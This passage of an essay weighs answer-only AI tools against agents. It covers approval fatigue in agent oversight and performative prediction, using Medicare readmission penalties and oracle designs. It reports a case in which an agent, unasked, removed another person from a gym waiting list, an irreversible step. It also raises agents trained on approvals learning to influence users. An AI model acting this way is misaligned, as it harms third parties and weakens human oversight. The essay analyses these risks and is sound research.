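Gwern's other argument is that agents should be more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own data and computations should learn more than one that receives a fixed dataset. He adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can decline to act whenever acting wouldn't help. As he notes, this assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof also doesn't show how large the agent's advantage would be.

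Choosing which data to collect can reduce how much is needed. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature at which a material fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If it tests random temperatures, it will need a thousand tests or more. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, each test halves that range, so ten are enough.

Letting a network choose its computations can help in a similar way, because it can work longer on difficult inputs than on easy ones. One of Gwern's examples is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves of human players, then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself and exploring positions that had never come up in human games.

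Experiments support many of these gains, but they don't show that the finished system has to act in the world. A system can choose its training examples without spending anyone's money. AlphaGo practised on a simulated board, and after training it could have shown a person its preferred move to consider, which is all that Karnofsky's definition of a tool requires.

The argument is harder to answer when a system has to interact with people to learn. Gwern's list of improvements includes rewarding a system when users find its results useful, and consequence-invariant training rules this out. A developer who wants the most useful system therefore has a reason to choose training that can also teach it to steer outcomes.

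*Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool looking for the best use of its owner's resources may find that the tool itself is one of the most valuable. Its best plan could then be for the owner to let it act. The tool could recommend this without any desire for freedom, simply because it had accurately estimated what it could do.

### The prediction in late 2026

By 2023, chatbots had made question-answering tools widely familiar. In a forum discussion that year, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, one commenter credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing such tools so early. But the commenter thought Gwern was winning the argument, because developers were turning the new systems into agents as fast as they could.

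Later events support that judgement. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that orders goods and fills in forms on websites. *Introducing Operator* described it as turning AI "from a passive tool to an active participant". In December 2026, the company extended its personal assistants, called dots, to cheaper subscriptions. According to *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot can notice that a television its user recently bought is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's policy, and start a refund request once the user approves.

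Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that Dots can also sign in to websites with stored passwords, and that a related feature lets American users approve and complete purchases inside ChatGPT. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, described the wider release as part of OpenAI's competition with Meta's assistant. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

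The change is uneven across fields. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined nearly a million actions that agents took through the company's public programming interface. Software engineering accounted for almost half of them, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

Karnofsky was therefore wrong about which form the leading companies would choose. But developers can still separate the calculation from the execution, as he claimed. The same model can answer questions in a chat window or run commands, depending on the software around it. This also makes it easy to turn an answer-only system into an agent, because a developer can add the execution step without building a new model.

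The companies' choices are good evidence for Gwern's economic argument but poor evidence for his argument about intelligence, because sales can confirm that customers want agents but not that a tool would have been unable to do the same intellectual work. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion site to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes both kinds of claim, arguing that AI companies build agents because customers want them and that training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave like an agent anyway.

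### How closely people check what they approve

Many agents still ask permission before they act, which should give their users some of the protection of a tool. Lu and Bengio describe a case in which an agent didn't ask. An Australian man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked it whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a place, and removed the first person on the list. He told it to undo this at once, but it couldn't. If it had shown him the option first, he would probably have refused.

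Coding agents often ask users to approve commands that are hard to judge. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests. This figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe and a perfect reviewer would approve those too.

The same article describes a more direct test, in which the company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. These rates are too low to support much confidence in routine approval, even allowing for the test's limits. The testers weren't working on their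 own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, and the company was making a case for dropping the requests. In August 2026, the company began replacing these requests by default with an automated check.

Some approval requests also omit information the reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that human review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, users had allowed every action in advance, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

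Longer plans make this worse. A reviewer has to understand each step, remember the earlier ones, and work out what all the steps will do together. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how experienced programmers cope by taking shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. People who delegate more work also get less practice at it, so they become worse at spotting mistakes. Anthropic's data on its programming interface fit this account, because people were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones.

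Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop through training. If developers train a system on users' approvals, and users approve plans they haven't checked, training will favour plans that look acceptable to a tired user. The system would then have an incentive to influence its users, even if it could only propose plans.

Some evidence suggests that people can supervise agents in other ways. Anthropic found that experienced users let its coding agent run without approval in over 40 per cent of sessions, compared with about 20 per cent for newer users. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. When the agent presented whole plans before starting, users rejected 39 per cent of them. They may have rejected many for reasons of taste, but they were evidently reading them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research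 Priorities* (2026) includes reviewing plans before execution and warning about irreversible actions among its remedies for approval fatigue.

### Proposals to stay with tools

Commercial pressure doesn't make agents inevitable. A commenter on Karnofsky's objection pointed out that, as far as anyone knows, no country has built a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread lasting radiation. The commenter conceded that such a weapon needs a large infrastructure and political will, while someone with a powerful enough computer might be able to build an agent with only the right knowledge. Gwern himself expects regulation and fear of rare disasters to slow the change in some fields.

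In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions the assumption that very capable AI must resemble a single mind with a goal. He describes general intelligence as a collection of services, each built for its own tasks. Gwern summarises the report as arguing that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. The spread of general-purpose assistants is evidence against that forecast, but it doesn't show that services can't be built this way.

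A government could also restrict agents by law while encouraging tools. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a forum post, considers this policy and objects that researchers will build agents anyway. By then, those agents would have better planning tools to use, so their abilities could jump suddenly. The post even raises the possibility of speeding up work on agents and slowing down work on planning tools. That conclusion depends on the restriction failing. If it held long enough, people could use the tools to study the dangers first, as Karnofsky had hoped.

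Existing law mostly regulates supervision. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to override them. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically exercise such oversight at every decision. A rule that only required someone to click "approve" would keep a human in the process without restoring the judgement that Karnofsky expected from a tool's user.

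Lu and Bengio propose giving part of this work to a non-agentic predictor such as Scientist AI. If an agent wanted to install a software patch, the predictor would estimate the chances that the patch would fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Separate software would compare these estimates with fixed limits, then allow the patch, block it or refer it to a person. People would have fewer decisions to make, and fatigue wouldn't affect the predictor's estimates after 50 requests. But the whole system is still an agent, and its safety depends on the predictor's estimates and on who sets the limits.

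### Conversion and influence

Approval steps and restrictions on agents address the danger that someone will turn a tool into an agent. They do much less about a tool that influences the world without becoming an agent. Gwern again uses the route planner as an example. Drivers in Los Angeles and elsewhere have accused navigation apps of making traffic worse, which can happen when each driver's quickest route slows everyone down.

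If a company installed the same planner in driverless taxis, the planner would become part of an agent. Having people drive again would reverse this, but traffic would hardly change if they followed the same directions. Reducing the congestion would require changing the directions or what drivers gain by following them.

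## What honest predictions do once payments depend on them

Since 2012, Medicare has fined hospitals based on their excess readmission ratios, so a hospital can save money by lowering its ratio. The program has run long enough to compare the theory of performative prediction with what happened, and to ask whether any of the oracle designs would have made a difference.

### Four assumptions and the hospital record

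| Assumption in the theory | Hospital record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The same model always produces the same reaction | Readmissions fell at different speeds under one kind of model, as its link to payment changed | Conflicts |
| A small change in the model causes a small shift in the data | CMS has never run two slightly different models side by side | Untested |
| Gaming leaves the outcome unchanged | Extra diagnoses change only the patient's features, but observation billing changes the recorded outcome | Fits coding, conflicts with rebilling |
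| One loss captures what matters | The model's error includes neither observation stays nor deaths | Conflicts |

The first assumption, as Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues state it, requires that deploying the same model at two different times produce the same data. CMS used the same kind of model before and after it began fining hospitals, yet recorded readmissions fell fastest after the penalty law passed and before the first fines. If hospitals were responding to anything, it was news about how CMS would use the model. A distribution map for hospitals therefore needs the payment rule, π, as a second input, which makes it *D*(θ, π). Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a version of the theory in which the environment has a memory. This would allow for hospitals learning from experience, but it doesn't represent the payment rule.

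Some of the change in the records had nothing to do with the model. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of research on performative prediction, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) call such shifts exogenous and shifts that a model causes endogenous. The longer claim form of 2011 caused an exogenous shift. A distribution map covers only endogenous shifts, so anyone who estimates the map from hospital data must first remove the exogenous ones, and researchers still disagree about how much of the change came from the new form.

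There is only indirect evidence on the second assumption. CMS refits its model every year, but patients, treatments and billing rules change in the same year. The incentive in the payment formula changes abruptly at the peer median, since only a hospital above it avoids a penalty by preventing a readmission. The tests around day 30 found no overall jump in the use of observation, which suggests that hospitals don't react sharply to thresholds. But those tests examine a deadline in the rules rather than a change in the model, so they don't measure the sensitivity that the theorems require.

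The third assumption belongs to strategic classification. Fybish and Susnjak give a hospital example, in which a patient who knows that "high-risk" patients get extra follow-up care exaggerates her symptoms before discharge. Heavier diagnosis coding works the same way. Observation billing differs because it involves two outcomes: whether the patient came back (*y*) and whether CMS counts the return (*r*). A hospital can change *r* without changing *y*, and CMS fits its model to *r*. The general theory allows for this, since a distribution map can include any change in the data, but its theorems about retraining then guarantee only a stable prediction of *r*.

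### Three hospitals with the same score

The fourth assumption does the most damage when it fails. Suppose three hospitals each treat 100 heart failure patients a year, of whom 20 relapse and return as inpatients. Each hospital then reduces its recorded readmissions to 14 by a different method:

| | Better discharge care | Observation billing | Refused beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who relapse | 14 | 20 | 20 |
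| Recorded readmissions | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Observation stays | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Deaths at home | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Expected squared error of a 14% forecast | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

A model that forecasts 14 per cent is calibrated at all three hospitals, and retraining leaves it unchanged. Its error has even fallen, from 0.16 to 0.12, much as in the radiotherapy example. The third hospital is an invented extreme, and the evidence on deaths does not suggest that real hospitals behaved like it. But if they had, checking the model's accuracy or stability would not have revealed it.

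In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) argue that almost every institutional problem has several objectives, while an algorithm minimises a single loss. They would judge a model by its effects in the world, compared with what the institution was doing before. Their argument is philosophical and draws on years of work with governments. They don't test it, but the three hospitals illustrate why it is plausible. If CMS added deaths to the loss, somebody would have to decide how many readmissions are as bad as one death. De Unánue and Sobrino think the people affected and their representatives should make that kind of choice, because it is political and an engineer has no special authority over it.

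### Would an oracle have stopped the rebilling?

Imagine that CMS had replaced its regression with one of the oracle designs and kept the payment rule. The test is whether a hospital above its peer median would still have gained by billing a return visit as observation. In the earlier worked example, each readmission that left the count saved about 2.4 payments in penalties. If an observation stay pays a quarter of the inpatient rate, the hospital's gain is:

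penalty avoided − payment lost = 2.4 − 0.75 = 1.65 payments

This calculation does not depend on how the predictor was trained or whether it has goals. The regression was already indifferent to the result, so making a predictor indifferent to outcomes would not change the hospital's 1.65 payments.

The counterfactual oracle fails the test because hospitals have to bill their patients before they know whether their ratios will be hidden. Suppose CMS hid 1 per cent of the ratios at random and cancelled the fines that went with them. A hospital would still expect to save 99 per cent of 2.4 payments, so its gain would fall only from 1.65 to about 1.63. The design also relies on hidden cases to show what would happen without the answer, which works when people react to reading a forecast. But hospitals react to the prospect of being scored, so the hidden cases would contain almost as much rebilling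 as the published ones.

A low-bandwidth oracle that could only answer "fine" or "no fine" would have no room for a manipulative message, but it might make things worse, because a single readmission could then decide whether a borderline hospital paid the whole fine or nothing. Hudson's competing predictors would not solve the problem either. Each would gain by forecasting the recorded count more accurately than its rival, so the one that anticipated the rebilling would score higher, and the hospital would still profit from rebilling even though the forecast was honest.

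Scientist AI comes closest to passing, though not because it lacks goals. Bengio and colleagues would record a bill as a claim by the hospital and have the Predictor estimate whether the claim was true. It might infer from drug orders, nursing notes and length of stay that an "outpatient" had received ordinary inpatient care. If CMS based its penalties on that estimate, hospitals would gain little by changing the label, but they would then have a motive to change the notes. The argument for the Predictor's honesty requires that nobody has adversarially selected its data, but the penalty gives thousands of hospitals a financial interest in what the data contain.

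The Scaffold could also withhold the ratios if its designers had listed rebilling as a harm. This would work only because the payment rule would then have no number to apply, and Congress could achieve the same result by repealing the penalty. Bengio and colleagues don't claim to solve this problem, since their safety case excludes deliberate misuse by people.

### Forecasting what a score will do

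An oracle could have been more useful before the payments began. In 2010, officials could have asked it for separate forecasts of readmissions, observation stays, emergency visits and deaths under three policies: publish nothing, publish the ratios, or publish them and fine hospitals. Scientist AI and the designs that forecast each action separately can answer such questions. Congress might have learned from a good answer that the recorded readmission rate would fall more than the number of patients coming back.

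Such a forecast has no performative effects if its target is what Boeken and colleagues call forecast-invariant, meaning that the forecast makes no further difference to the target once the action is specified. "Deaths if CMS publishes the ratios without fines" nearly qualifies. It would stop qualifying if hospitals learned something from the forecast itself, for instance that many of them would probably switch to observation billing.

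The harder problem is getting evidence of a score's effect. CMS calculates every ratio from a hospital's records, so two hospitals with identical records in the same peer group have always received the same score. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed for predictions in general that no one can separate the effect of the score from the effect of whatever produced it using records like these. They also found that when a new model replaces the one in use during data collection, a forecaster who ignores the predictions' influence makes an extra error that grows with the square of that influence, at least if the effect is linear. Attaching money to a score presumably increases its influence, so a forecaster who had learned only from the years when scores were published without payments attached would be least reliable about the most important change, the start of payments.

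A more capable oracle could draw on economics and the history of other payment schemes, which would help, but it would still answer only the question it was asked. If officials had asked only about readmissions, it would have been correct to answer that they would fall.

### How far the hospital case carries

A defender of answer-only AI can fairly object that the fault lies in the payment rule. Congress attached the fines, and thermometer readings would cause trouble too if a law fined schools for every pupil with a fever. Economists have long called this Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that performative prediction is broader, since drivers can ruin a traffic forecast without trying to manipulate anything. The hospital case falls under Goodhart's law, which applies with or without AI.

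The objection settles who is to blame. It also limits what we can conclude from "it only answers questions", because that phrase describes the system but not what other people have connected to it. Someone who assessed only CMS's regression would have found nothing wrong with it.

Human institutions can also correct their mistakes, and this one has tried. The 2016 law that created the peer groups also ordered MedPAC to investigate whether hospitals were moving patients into observation to avoid fines. MedPAC concluded that they were not, according to Sheehy and colleagues. CMS has since added Medicare Advantage patients to the count. These corrections were slow and remain incomplete. The peer groups took effect six years after the first fines, and the penalty still excludes observation stays. The corrections were possible because the formula is public and outsiders could reanalyse the claims.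 Outsiders would have less to examine if the predictor were opaque, and less time to examine it if its users adapted within days.

The harm is in dispute. Wright and colleagues think the question of observation stays should now be considered settled, and some of their further checks support them. Hospitals fined in the first year were no more likely than others to increase observation. Observation also did not grow significantly faster for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease than for comparable conditions, either after CMS announced that the programme would cover the disease or after the fines for it began.

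Sheehy and colleagues accept these findings but still want the programme reformed. They think hospitals were mostly using observation as CMS's rules direct, and that the readmission count became a less reliable measure because more hospital care fell outside inpatient billing. If so, the record is weak evidence that hospitals game predictions. It is better evidence that payments can go on depending on a number after its meaning has changed. Retraining wouldn't reveal this failure, since each new model would fit the new records well.

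The last objection is that a regression can reveal little about a far more capable oracle. This is correct about whether such an oracle would learn to steer, and the hospital record provides no evidence on that question. Greater capability, however, could make it either harder or easier for people to game the predictions. A better predictor might detect rebilled stays, but a hospital could also ask an equally good oracle which billing choices would lower its ratio, and an honest answer would list them. Recent research doesn't resolve this. Fybish and Susnjak, and De Unánue and Sobrino, offer frameworks for thinking about deployed models, but neither paper measures what happens when an AI system's score determines somebody's payment.

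### Counting more, and keeping some outcomes out of the formula

If hospitals can gain by moving patients from a counted category to an uncounted one, the obvious remedy is to count both. CMS's measure of excess days in acute care does this. According to Physician's Weekly, a study by Wadhera's group found that more than a quarter of hospitals would change penalty status if CMS used excess days instead of readmissions. The researchers recommended that CMS consider the change, but acknowledged that it wouldn't address heavier diagnosis coding or patients' poverty.

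Counting more outcomes would still leave some out. Sheehy and colleagues note that a count that included observation stays and emergency visits would still miss surgery at independent outpatient centres. If a patient has an operation at such a centre and a complication puts her in hospital a week later, the centre faces no readmission penalty.

For now, CMS keeps the excess-days measures in a separate programme. A hospital that fails to report its data loses a quarter of its annual payment increase, regardless of the results. The 2026 payment rule adds a measure for diabetes patients. Tying payment to reporting gives hospitals a reason to submit their data and much less reason to improve it artificially, although public results can still affect a hospital's reputation.

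Deaths need separate tracking, because a count of return visits misses patients who die at home without returning. CMS will report revised death rates for five conditions and procedures from fiscal 2028. From fiscal 2032, it will use the revised rates in a programme that withholds 2 per cent of hospitals' base payments and redistributes the money according to performance. This offsets some of the incentive to cut readmissions regardless of the harm to patients. Death is also much harder to relabel than an admission. But a hospital can still make its death rate look better by recording more illnesses, so the rate becomes a less reliable check once money depends on it. There is a case for keeping at least one important outcome out of every payment formula, to check the others against.

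### Delaying publication at random

Tu, Donovan and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned 86 hospital organisations in Ontario to have their results published in January 2004 or September 2005 (*Effectiveness of Public Report Cards for Improving the Quality of Cardiac Care*). The report cards showed how often each hospital gave recommended care, such as aspirin within six hours of arrival. No payment depended on them. The researchers sent their own nurses to read the patients' charts, because hospitals in earlier report-card schemes had gamed the data. They tracked deaths but didn't publish any hospital's death rate.

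Early publication made little difference to the published measures. Recommended care for heart attack improved by 1.5 percentage points more in the early group than in the delayed group (95 per cent confidence interval −2.2 to 5.1), and care for heart failure by 0.6 points more (−4.5 to 5.7). Yet deaths within 30 days of a heart attack were 2.5 points lower in the early group (0.1 to 4.9). In a survey, 73 per cent of early hospitals said they had begun improving heart attack care in response, compared with 47 per cent of delayed hospitals. The difference in deaths may be real, since hospitals made many local changes that an average of twelve measures could miss. It may also be due to chance, since the result is barely significant and deaths were one of many secondary outcomes.

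The trial shows both the value of a random delay and its limits. Heart attack care improved by 8.2 points at the early hospitals, but it improved by 7.1 points at the delayed hospitals anyway. Without the delayed group, the researchers might have credited the report cards with the full 8.2 points. But several delayed hospitals began making changes after hearing about the early results, which had reached an estimated 12 million Canadians through the news. That would have made the effect of publication look smaller than it was.

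Small effects also need very large trials. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose testing for performative effects by giving people random predictions and comparing what happens to them. If the outcome occurs at rate *a* in one group and *b* in the other, the minimum number of people in each group is about:

*N* = 3.84 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²] / [2(*a* − *b*)²]

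The 3.84 is the usual threshold for statistical significance. To have about a 50 per cent chance of detecting a fall in readmissions from 20 to 10 per cent, a trial would need about 98 patients in each group. It would need about 3,000 for a fall from 20 to 18 per cent, and about 64,000 for a rise in deaths from 8.0 to 8.3 per cent, the size of effect at issue in the dispute over heart failure. An 80 per cent chance of detection would take roughly twice as many patients in each case. A trial that randomised whole hospitals would need more again, because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar results.

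Gower-Winter and Krempl call effects too small to detect in a given sample "regions of indistinguishability". A change of a few tenths of a percentage point in the death rate would be far too small to detect in a pilot of a few dozen hospitals. Data from all of Medicare could reveal smaller effects, since it pays for hundreds of thousands of stays a year for the original three conditions.

Giving doctors random prognoses would be unethical in most hospitals, but delaying an accurate score is much less objectionable. For its new sepsis measure, CMS plans to send every hospital confidential estimates for two years before the fines begin. If it sent them to a randomly chosen half of hospitals first, it could compare deaths and returns to hospital of every kind between the two halves. Both halves would know that fines were coming, so the comparison would measure the effect of the information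 alone. To measure the effect of the fines, CMS would have to start them at different times for different hospitals.

### Separating the estimate from the payment

The most direct safeguard is not to base payments on the model's output. Many hospitals use their own readmission models to decide which patients should get a follow-up call or visit, which is Fybish and Susnjak's running example. These hospitals want the score to be right, because a wrong one sends a nurse to the wrong patient. Their model may closely resemble the one CMS uses for fines. Fybish and Susnjak suggest judging a deployment by how strongly its predictions influence events and how serious the results could be. Attaching a payment can raise both without any change to the model.

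However, separating scores from fines can reduce the benefit to patients. If Atul Gupta is right that the penalties reduced both readmissions and deaths from heart attack, a score without a fine would have prevented fewer of both. The Ontario report cards carried no fines and did little to improve the care they measured.

Sheehy and colleagues suggest a compromise: CMS would keep tracking readmissions but waive the penalty for hospitals that invest in the recommended ways of reducing them among disadvantaged patients. Hospitals already spend an average of $300 to $600 per patient on preventing readmissions. A hospital would then protect its income by doing things that an auditor can check, and would gain less from moving a patient out of the readmission count. It could still spend money on programmes that don't work, and CMS would need the figures for readmissions, observation stays and deaths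 to find out.
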